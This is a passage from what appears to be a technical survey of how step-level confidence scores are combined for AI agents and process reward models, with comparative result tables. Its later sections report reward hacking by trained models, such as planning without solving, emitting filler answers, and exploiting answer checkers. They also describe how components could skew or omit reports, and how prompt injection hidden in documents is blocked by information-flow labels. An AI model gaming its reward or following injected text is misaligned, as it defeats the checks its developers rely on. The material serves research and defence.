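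The experiments used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, trained on two tasks. In GSM8K, it solved mathematics problems with a calculator in about five steps. In CoQA, it answered a series of questions about a passage, averaging 13.5 questions per conversation. In the main comparison, an answer or conversation counted as right only if every step was right. The table gives AUROC for six ways of measuring confidence.

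| Source of confidence | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Untrained Llama as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Trained scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Internal activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

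Checking by step was better for all six on CoQA, but for only three on GSM8K. CoQA suits checking by step because each question has its own answer, and a judge that reads 13 of them at once can easily miss one mistake. In a mathematics problem, the later steps help show whether an earlier one made sense, which may be why GPT-4.1 mini did much better when it saw the whole solution.

The trained scorer had the best results. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the wrong CoQA conversations, it also flagged 73% of the right ones when it scored the conversation as a whole, but 17% when it scored each answer. It needed training examples with a label for every step, which Mavi and colleagues produced with GPT-5.

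Step checks can also find right answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning, which happened in 60 of 879 GSM8K problems. The trained scorer flagged 60% of these when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole solution. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 30% by step and 50% from the whole solution. These flags are useful for auditing the reasoning, but they count as false alarms if only the answer matters.

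This comparison doesn't show that the minimum is better than the product, because Mavi and colleagues combined the step scores only by taking the minimum. Checking by step also changed what the scorer read, as well as how the scores were combined.

The CoQA accuracies show how far the product and weakest-link rules can be from the joint probability. The model answered 81.2% of individual questions correctly and got 16.1% of conversations completely right. With 13.5 independent questions per conversation, the product would be about 6%. That estimate is too low partly because errors probably cluster in difficult conversations and partly because conversations differ in length. A cap at the average question's accuracy would allow a forecast as high as 81%, five times the actual rate.

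### Learning how to combine the steps

A developer with records of past runs can use them to learn a rule for combining step confidences. The learned rule in the table of question chains is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs were the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the four step confidences, and the number of steps. It reduced the ECE from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. Training it required only the outcome of each whole chain. The improvement came mostly from correcting the model's overconfidence, because the inputs didn't show how the steps depended on each other.

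According to Lin and colleagues, Holistic Trajectory Calibration calculates features of the agent's behaviour over the whole run, from broad trends to the stability of individual steps, and uses a simple model to turn them into a probability of success. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks and found that it could be well calibrated and rank runs well, including on kinds of task outside its training data. Training it requires past runs with known outcomes, but not labels for individual steps. Lin and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

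SAUP, another method from 2025, gives more weight to steps in risky situations. If Uₙ is the uncertainty of step n and Wₙ is its weight, the score for a run of N steps is

U = √[(W₁²U₁² + … + W_N²U_N²) / N].

Suppose the three refund steps have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. With weights of 1, the score is 0.13. Doubling the weight of the judgement about the clause raises it to 0.24. The result is a ranking score, so a developer would have to calibrate it before treating it as a probability.

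SAUP's learned version uses a hidden Markov model to infer the agent's situation at each step, which isn't observed directly, from a sequence of observations. Training the model requires labels for these situations, which are harder to get than the final outcome because somebody has to read the run and judge where it started to go wrong. According to Matsnev, SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that use only the last step.

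Bouchard and Chauhan had no such labels, so they tried simpler versions that weighted each step by its position, or by how far the run had drifted from the task and how poorly the tool's response matched the action. These versions had an average AUROC of about 0.43 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.53 for the best fixed rule, which used only the last turn. Bouchard and Chauhan don't treat this as a test of SAUP itself, because they also lacked the written reasoning it uses.

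### Which rules have calibration results

Training on past outcomes can correct a forecast that is too high or too low, but recalibrating a single score can't make it better at ranking successful runs above failed ones. This limit matters for the agents that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested. Calibration had improved in recent models, but discrimination, the ability to tell successful runs from failed ones, had not improved on GAIA.

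Many of the experiments on agents measured only ranking.

| Way of combining steps | Calibration tested by | Ranking tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Lin and colleagues; Matsnev | Lin and colleagues; Matsnev |
| Minimum | Matsnev; Mavi and colleagues, for GSM8K answers | Matsnev; Bouchard and Chauhan; Mavi and colleagues |
| Mean | Matsnev; Bouchard and Chauhan | Matsnev; Bouchard and Chauhan |
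| Last step | Matsnev | Matsnev; Bouchard and Chauhan |
| First step | none of these studies | Bouchard and Chauhan |
| Bayesian network | Donaldson and colleagues | Donaldson and colleagues |

The tests of Dempster's rule combined retrieved passages, company reports or paragraphs of court cases, not the successive steps of an agent.

Of these studies, only Matsnev's compares the calibration of the minimum and the product on the same agent runs. The agents' step confidences in that study were much too high. When tasks usually fail, such overconfidence favours the rule that lowers the confidences most. A fairer comparison would recalibrate the step confidences on separate runs before applying both rules. It would then compare the results with how often all the steps were right and how often the task succeeded.

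## Using step scores to rank answers

A developer can often raise a model's accuracy by having it write many solutions to the same problem and picking one. In best-of-N selection, a process reward model scores every step of each of the N solutions. A rule combines each solution's step scores into one score, and the system returns the highest-scoring solution. Most comparisons of these rules use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer.

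The choice of rule can change which solution ranks first. Suppose solution A has three steps, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Solution B has six steps, with a score of 0.75 for the first and 0.95 for each of the others.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.75 | A |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.58 | A |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.92 | B |
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.95 | B |

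The mean dilutes B's weak first step, and the last-step score excludes it. The minimum and the product can also produce different rankings. If B's first step had scored 0.90, B would rank first by the minimum, but A would still rank first by the product (0.73 against 0.70) because B has more steps to multiply.

### Conflicting results on mathematics problems

The debate started with a 2023 OpenAI experiment, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. With the product rule, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of the problems. Picking the most common answer gave 69.6%, and a reward model trained only on final answers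 gave 72.4%.

They also tried using the minimum step score. They tested each rule twice because some steps were labeled neutral, meaning they were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral steps count as right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral steps count as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst of these results differ by only four problems out of 500, too few to prefer either rule. Lightman and colleagues kept the product, though they noted that it slightly favours short solutions. This can be reasonable, since a longer solution may contain more chances to go wrong. But if a solution splits one step scored at 0.90 into two smaller ones, each should score about 0.95. If the reward model gives both 0.90, the product falls to 0.81 only because of how the solution is laid out.

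Human labels are expensive, so many developers simulate them. They take a solution up to a certain step, have a model finish it several times, and label the step by how many of the continuations reach the right answer. For reward models trained this way, by contrast, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that ranking answers by the minimum or product of their step scores worked much worse than ranking them by their highest step score. Both were even worse than using a model trained to judge only whole solutions.

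Using the maximum step score worked partly because early steps tended to get low scores, so the highest score usually came from a later step. Without that pattern, the maximum seems a strange choice, because one good step can't make a bad solution correct.

Wang, Li and colleagues then tested whether the type of label was responsible. A soft label is the share of continuations from a step that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. They trained three reward models with each type, using eight continuations per step, and measured how often the chosen solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems were correct.

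| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma, tuned for mathematics questions | Mistral, tuned for mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, minimum | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

For all three models, the better rule depended on whether the labels were soft or hard. Soft labels underrate good steps, because the model that finishes the solution may make its own mistakes later. This hurts the minimum, which depends on the lowest score. Hard labels hurt the maximum because they overrate bad steps, counting a step as right if even one continuation gets lucky.

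In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) also trained a process reward model on soft labels, using 16 continuations per step. They found that the last step's score worked better than the minimum or the product, and suspected that their result differed from earlier work because of the labels. Using only the last score makes a process reward model work like a model that scores whole solutions, but theirs still chose better answers than a model trained to do that. They attributed this to the training on individual steps, which they thought helped even though only the last score was used.

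### What a step score estimates

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a more general explanation in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). A score trained on human labels estimates whether one step is right, so taking the product or the minimum of the scores makes sense. A score trained on simulated continuations estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. This already includes the risk of error in later steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times.

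Solution B shows the difference. With human labels, the 0.75 means that the first step has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and five good steps afterwards don't remove that chance. With simulated labels, it means that three-quarters of the continuations from the first step would succeed. By the last step, the solution is complete and the estimate has risen to 0.95, so the earlier doubt about how the solution would continue no longer applies.

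Multiplication can still work with simulated labels if it uses the change at each step instead of the score itself:

0.75 × (0.95/0.75) × (0.95/0.95) × … × (0.95/0.95) = 0.95.

Everything cancels except the last score, so the better solution depends on how the developer trained the reward model. With human labels, A is more likely to be correct at every step (0.73 against 0.58), but with simulated labels, B is more likely to have the right answer (0.95 against 0.85).

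The labelling in Lightman and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to multiply step scores. Their labellers stopped at the first mistake, so every step they labelled followed only correct steps. A score trained on those labels estimates the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, which is the factor multiplied in the chain rule.

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions for six reward models. The first two started from the same Qwen model, but one was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of simulated labels, and the other on Lightman and colleagues' human labels.

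| Reward model | Labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on Math-Shepherd | simulated | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, trained on human labels | human | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | simulated | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | simulated | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | simulated | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
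| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | simulated, then checked by a language model | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The first two rows fit the explanation, though the gaps are only about a point. The next three don't, because the product or the minimum did slightly better than the last-step score, which should have won. The last step's advantage in the first row also disappeared when a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions (69.3% against 69.5% for the product). Zhang and colleagues call the last step significantly better for simulated labels, but these averages only weakly support that claim.

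The explanation can be right about what the scores mean and still predict little about which rule works best. In four of the public reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum and the last-step score were the same for those solutions. Math-Shepherd's developers also used hard labels, and Wang, Li and colleagues had found that the minimum worked fairly well with such labels.

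The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of rule. Picking the most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, more often than any rule in the first five rows.

### Unsupervised scores and geometric means

More recent papers use different rules. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a solution's score as the product of its step probabilities. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use the last step's score in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

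Gadetsky and colleagues trained their reward model without human labels or known answers. For each solution, they chose a possible location for the first mistake, marked that step wrong and marked every earlier step right. They then gave the marked solutions to a language model, and the probabilities it assigned to the marks measured how plausible each location was. The language model judged about 13 solutions together, because language models tend to judge more reliably when they can compare cases. The reward model was then trained to find the most plausible locations. In a separate experiment, they used the reward model's scores to train other models, with a method in which the reward is approximately the lowest step score.

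For best-of-8 selection, they compared two rules on solutions from four models. The figures are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1% | 42.1% |

These scores are meant to estimate whether each step is right, so on Zhang and colleagues' account the product should have had an advantage. One possible reason it didn't is that the prompt tells the model to mark every step after a mistake as wrong. If the reward model learned to do this, its last score already estimates whether the whole solution is right, and multiplying all the scores counts low scores on early steps again.

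Another option is the geometric mean, which avoids the product's penalty for length. A very low score still lowers the geometric mean more than an ordinary mean. For solutions A and B it gives 0.90 and 0.91, so B ranks slightly higher.

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean for problems with images, such as geometry diagrams, where the reasoning in a solution can be valid but based on a misread image. The system has the model list the visual facts that each step relies on, and a second model independently extracts facts from the image. If the two lists don't match, the system moves the scores of the steps that depend on the image towards 0.5, the neutral value.

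Choosing among eight solutions this way raised accuracy by 8.8 to 9.8 percentage points over a single attempt, depending on the size of the model that wrote them. With VisualPRM, an earlier reward model for images, accuracy was 41.4% instead of 41.7% for the smallest model and 50.7% instead of 55.2% for the largest. The two systems differ in their training and in the check on visual facts, so the gap can't be attributed to the geometric mean.

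Moving scores towards 0.5 also changes what they mean. If the reward model scored a step at 0.10 and the visual facts are in doubt, the step's score rises, and so does the score of the whole solution. A score near 0.5 may mean that the system has no reliable evidence about the step, rather than that half of such steps are right.

### Why good selection doesn't show calibration

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the solutions to each problem. A model could score all the solutions to a hard problem at about 0.9 and all the solutions to an easy one at about 0.2, and still choose well if it ranked them correctly within each problem. An AUROC calculated over all the problems together would reveal that the scores aren't comparable between problems, but best-of-N accuracy would not.

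Lightman and colleagues' reward model selects solutions well, but its calibration is imperfect. They noticed that it slightly overestimated the chance that a step was correct, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the reward model gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Multiplying these scores compounds the overconfidence, as it did in Lin and colleagues' chains of questions, but the product can still rank the solutions usefully.

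Choosing the highest score can also make that score less trustworthy. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a problem, all of them wrong, and the reward model scores 2% of wrong solutions above 0.95. If these errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 64 scores above 0.95, in which case the system returns a wrong answer with high confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this problem with several of their reward models, where accuracy started to fall once there were many solutions to choose from.

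Best-of-N tests also grade only the final answer, so they come closer to testing conclusion confidence than joint confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured both how well reward models select answers and how well they find mistakes. To measure mistake-finding, they used ProcessBench, where a reward model must locate the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines the model's accuracy on solutions that contain a mistake with its accuracy on those that don't.

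| Labels used for training | Accuracy, best of 8 | F1, finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Written by a language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Written by people | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The models' ranking for selecting answers is the reverse of their ranking for finding mistakes. The differences in selection are small, but the best selector was clearly the worst at finding mistakes. Giving a high score to faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer does not hurt a reward model's results in best-of-N selection. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the mistake in an average of 14% of cases, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found it in 54%. Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model only on solutions where the simulated labels and a language model agreed about the location of the mistake.

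## How each rule can be gamed

A reward model that misses some faulty reasoning can still pick good answers from a fixed set. It does more damage when a developer trains a model to earn high scores from it, because training then favours whatever the reward model overrates, even if the trained model has no intent to deceive.

A vendor can also distort the combined confidence by skewing the confidence its component reports, for example because the shop pays the vendor for every refund that goes through automatically. An outsider, such as a customer, may supply a forged receipt or plant text in a document that the agent will read, and this can succeed even if no vendor has skewed its component's confidence.

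### Which changes move the result

The table shows how the minimum and the product respond to changes in the three refund reports.

| Change | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.95, 0.90, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Receipt raised from 0.95 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Judgement raised from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Clause and judgement reported as one step at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| A fourth input added at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

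Under the weakest-link rule, the receipt reader could report anything from 0.80 to 1 without changing the combined figure, so the rule gives it no incentive to be accurate. Training the components on the accuracy of the combined figure wouldn't help, because only the component with the lowest report would get any feedback. That component also has the most to gain from exaggerating.

Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who can add an input can block a decision. If the agent finds a forum post and gives it a confidence of 0.30, the minimum over all inputs falls to 0.30, even if the refund doesn't depend on the post. The remedy is to include only the inputs that the conclusion needs, and to combine corroborating sources before taking the minimum. The product rule needs the same precaution, since several mildly doubtful inputs can lower the product as much as one very doubtful input.

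The product depends on how a component divides its work. Two steps at 0.90 give 0.81, but reporting them as one step at 0.90 gives 0.90. The merged step's score is wrong because it should be the probability that all its parts are right. Merging two equally confident steps in this way doesn't change the minimum, but hiding the weakest step inside a stronger one raises it. Leaving a step out has the same effect on both rules as merging it into another step and keeping that other step's score.

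Bayesian pooling can be gamed by adding favourable reports or leaving out unfavourable ones. Each added report raises the odds again unless the system recognises it as a copy. To see the effect of omission, suppose five independent checks, each right 70% of the time, examine a fraudulent customer. There is a 47% chance that at least two of them wrongly find the customer genuine. If a component forwards only two favourable verdicts, the pooled probability that the customer is genuine rises from 0.5 to 0.84. With all five verdicts, two for and three against, it would be 0.30. The shop can prevent this by fixing the number of checks in advance and asking for every result.

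One overconfident source can also outweigh several careful ones. If three independent checks each put the probability that a customer is genuine at 0.10 and a fourth puts it at 0.999, pooling them from even prior odds gives 0.58. Limiting every likelihood ratio to between 1/9 and 9 lowers this to 0.01. Such a limit is reasonable because a likelihood ratio near 1,000 requires a false-pass rate of about one in a thousand, and a shop with a hundred known frauds can't establish a rate that low.

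With Dempster's rule, a source has the most influence if it leaves nothing on "don't know". The two fraud checks that each left 0.30 on "don't know" gave a combined belief of 0.91 in "genuine". If a third source puts all its mass on "not genuine", that belief falls to 0, and it would do so even with nine favourable checks. Each doctor in Zadeh's example had this veto, as does a Bayesian source that reports a probability of exactly 0. If the shop requires every source to leave at least 0.10 on "don't know", the third source can lower belief in "genuine" only to 0.50. With nine favourable checks, belief would stay above 0.99.

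### Training a model on summed step scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to write whatever earned them. A process reward model can supply a reward for each step, but the developer must decide how much credit a step gets for later steps. The usual method adds the step's own reward to the rewards for all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame this method for much of the reward hacking they saw, where a model's rewards rise while its answers get worse. They propose PURE, which bases credit on the lowest reward instead.

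Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues' experiment. A negative score means that a step looks wrong. The table shows one answer from training. The first three steps, which Cheng and colleagues call "thinking", plan the solution, and the other six carry it out.

| Step | Score | Credit from summing | Credit from PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
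| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Positive credit makes a step more likely, and negative credit makes it less likely. Summing therefore encourages all the thinking steps and discourages all the solution steps, and models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. In one example, the model described seven stages for evaluating a trigonometric expression but never calculated a value.

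In its exact form, minimum-based credit gives the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and zero to every step after it. Here the first seven steps would each get −0.70. PURE approximates this by adjusting the scores before adding them up:

adjusted score = score × exp(−score/T) / [sum of exp(−score/T) over all steps].

Low scores get most of the weight, especially when T is small. The table uses T = 1. With T = 0.1, which Cheng and colleagues used in training, the adjusted scores would add up to −0.66, close to the true minimum. PURE also removes the reward for padding. A hundred steps scored at 0.90 give a total reward of 90 under summation but 0.90 under PURE.

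The minimum still gives the model an incentive to stop early. If the model had stopped after its three thinking steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. Further steps can't raise the minimum, even when they complete a correct solution.

### What PURE improved, and what still failed

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems. They compared rewards from the step scores alone, from checking final answers alone, and from a mixture in which a tenth of the problems also had a known answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

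| Model | Before training | Step scores | Final answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With PURE, step scores worked about as well as checking every final answer, and training reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many updates. With summation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, even when a tenth of the problems had known answers. By update 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below its starting level.

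The mixture's advantage is less certain than it looks from the averages. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of it comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where the mixture solved 82.5% and the other two methods each solved 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averages 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for final answers. Cheng and colleagues also report results from the best saved version of each run, which inflates every method's scores.

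Lowering T from 0.1 to 0.01, which approximates the minimum more closely, reduced average accuracy from 45.6% to 42.8% in a shorter test on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was also 42.8% with T = 1.

Some reward hacking remained. One version of the training method compared each step with the average step in other answers to the same problem, which penalised answers with more steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, without the blank lines that the software used to separate steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by making the comparison per token.

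Every run that relied only on step scores eventually failed in another way. The model gave answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. This began at update 270 in the main run. The reward model's only input is the text so far, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum probably makes this worse, since adding a solution can lower the score but never raise it. Including known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main runs.

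Checks on final answers can be gamed too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, the model began writing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to answers with detectable repetition didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Comparing the minimum with other rewards

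PURE compares the minimum with the sum, so it doesn't show that the minimum is better than the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a step's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. For the refund, the three logarithms are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.22, which add up to −0.38, the logarithm of 0.684. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, extra steps can't raise this total. The thinking steps in the PURE example raised the total reward because their scores were positive, so using logarithms would remove the incentive to add them. A model trained with these rewards could still increase its total by leaving steps out.

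*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) reports a small experiment that trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores as the reward. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the maximum worked best and the product also improved accuracy, while the average and the minimum lowered it. On the harder MATH problems, all four lowered accuracy, and a reward model that judged whole solutions did best.

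These results seem to contradict PURE, but the experiments differ. Pan and colleagues gave the combined score as one reward at the end of the solution, whereas PURE also changes which steps get the credit. They also used a very weak model and different training settings for different rules. Their experiment is therefore poor evidence that the maximum is a good reward, but it does show that the minimum isn't reliably better than the product.

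More recent work on agents has found similar problems with adding up rewards. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. Its step rewards rose while its success fell. Phasing out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 fixed this, but the agent then averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone. *T1* (2026) warns that counting passed software tests can encourage an agent to prolong its run to pass more of them.

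*SWE-MILE* (2026) instead rewards a coding agent for the change in its progress at each step. If progress goes from 0.40 to 0.70, back to 0.40 and up to 0.70 again, the rewards are 0.30, −0.30 and 0.30. They add up to 0.30, the net improvement, so breaking something and repairing it earns nothing extra. An agent can still exploit errors in the measure of progress, so the paper goes too far in claiming that this method naturally prevents reward hacking. The method also limits the size of gains and losses differently, so they don't always cancel.

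### Doubt lost between components

A pipeline can also report too much confidence even when no component overstates its own. Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where one component makes an uncertain choice and the next receives it as plain text that looks settled.

In their example, an agent chooses between three search queries, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the same query in both cases, so the next component can't distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. Suppose that component reports 0.95 confidence in its reading of the search results. If the pipeline hasn't recorded the probability of the chosen query, it reports 0.95 overall. If it had recorded the 0.36, the weakest-link rule would give 0.36 and the product rule 0.34.

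Attaching a probability to the query would prevent this error, but it wouldn't show why the agent was uncertain. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest also passing on part of the model's internal activations. They had a small model use web search to answer each question 20 times, and treated widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. A classifier detected this uncertainty better from the activations than from the answer alone, from a numerical score or from a written description.

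This doesn't yet show that the next component would make better decisions. Activations are also hard for people to interpret, and sharing them requires access to both models' internals. For most pipelines, a probability with a short reason is more practical.

### Integrity labels

Computer security has a simpler way to keep a warning attached to data. In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a model that sorts data and programs into levels of integrity, or trustworthiness, and stops low-integrity data from corrupting anything at a higher level. In a variant called low-water-mark, a program drops to the level of the least trusted data it has read, and its output gets that level too.

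More recently, researchers have applied such labels to AI agents, mainly to prevent prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in data that an agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Once an agent reads an untrusted email, everything it writes is also untrusted, and the system blocks consequential actions based on that output. *SPA* (2026) applies the same rule to summaries, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted even if it sounds reliable.

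A strict version of this rule would make many agents useless, because reading one web page would prevent them from acting. FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, therefore stores untrusted data in variables that the agent can pass on without reading. A separate model with no access to tools can answer limited questions about the data, such as yes-or-no questions. FIDES stopped all the prompt-injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of policy with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

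For the refund agent, a yes-or-no question would keep hidden instructions in a receipt from reaching the part of the system that makes payments. But it wouldn't detect a forged date, and if the question is whether the purchase was within 30 days, one false "yes" is enough to get the refund approved.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the labels to agents that run commands on a computer. The system monitors which files and websites each command uses and gives the output the combined label of all of them. It requests human approval only when an action would break a policy. Compared with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for everything it couldn't guarantee to be safe, it made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent's task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office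 work and 9.7 points lower on the command-line benchmark. In a separate test without human approval, none of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded.

The minimum suits these labels better than it suits probabilities. An "untrusted" label means that an outsider could have influenced the output, which is true if an outsider could have influenced any input. The lowest input label is therefore the correct label for the output, whether or not the inputs are independent. Using the same trusted file twice, or using twenty trusted files, still gives a trusted output. Joint confidence, by contrast, depends on how many steps there are and how their errors are related.

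A label also doesn't show how often the output is right, since a trusted file can contain a mistake and an untrusted web page can be accurate. Gilda and Gilda's cap of 0.35 for an untested hypothesis might therefore work better as the label "untested", shown beside a separate probability.

Labels, like the minimum, are vulnerable to blocking, because one untrusted input can restrict everything that depends on it. Kim and colleagues' system even counts a file that a command opened but didn't read as an input. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call the gradual spread of restrictive labels "label creep". They simulated systems with different layouts, sizes and mixes of agents, and found that better design can reduce the loss of usefulness but not eliminate it.

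Some decisions therefore need controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a specific purpose, perhaps because it has a valid digital signature. The shop could endorse a receipt after matching it with its own payment records. But text in the receipt shouldn't be able to make the agent grant such an exception. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, guards against this by keeping the result untrusted if untrusted data led to the endorsement.

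### Remedies and their limits

Fixing the definition of each step prevents a component from raising the product by merging or omitting steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes defining a step as a challenge because models write in varied ways. Developers have tried scoring every token, merging neighbouring steps, and dividing the text according to the model's confidence. None of these is ideal when a model has an incentive to influence where steps begin and end. For the refund agent, the shop can require separate results for the receipt, the clause and the judgement, and treat a missing result as a failure. An agent with an open-ended task has no such list, but its software can at least record every tool call.

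Tracking sources helps mainly with repeated evidence. If the system records that a help article was copied from the policy page, it can count both as one source. It can also limit the combined influence of everything one outsider supplied. Tracking is less useful when the connection is indirect, as when two models learned the same error from their training data.

Models that read each other's answers are even harder to treat as separate sources. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) train a controller to choose whose answers each model in a debate sees, so that the minority doesn't simply adopt the majority's view. They combine the models' beliefs with Dempster's rule, which requires those beliefs to be independent. The beliefs aren't independent, because they are calculated from the similarity between each pair of answers, and the same similarity enters both models'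 beliefs.

Under independent scoring, the component that benefits from a high confidence score does not assign it, so it cannot exaggerate the score directly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), for example, gets step scores from a separate general-purpose model that is not trained along with the agent. But the agent can still learn what the scorer overrates. PURE's reward model was also separate, and it scored slightly higher on average on ProcessBench than the four earlier process reward models that Cheng and colleagues compared it with. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the usual tests measure how well a scorer finds errors or ranks solutions, but not how it behaves when someone optimises solutions against it. Developers therefore need to keep comparing the scores with real outcomes during training.

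A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a component its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate. If a step has a 0.80 chance of being right, reporting 0.80 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.16, and reporting 0.95 gives 0.1825. The extra penalty is the square of the exaggeration, here 0.15² = 0.0225.

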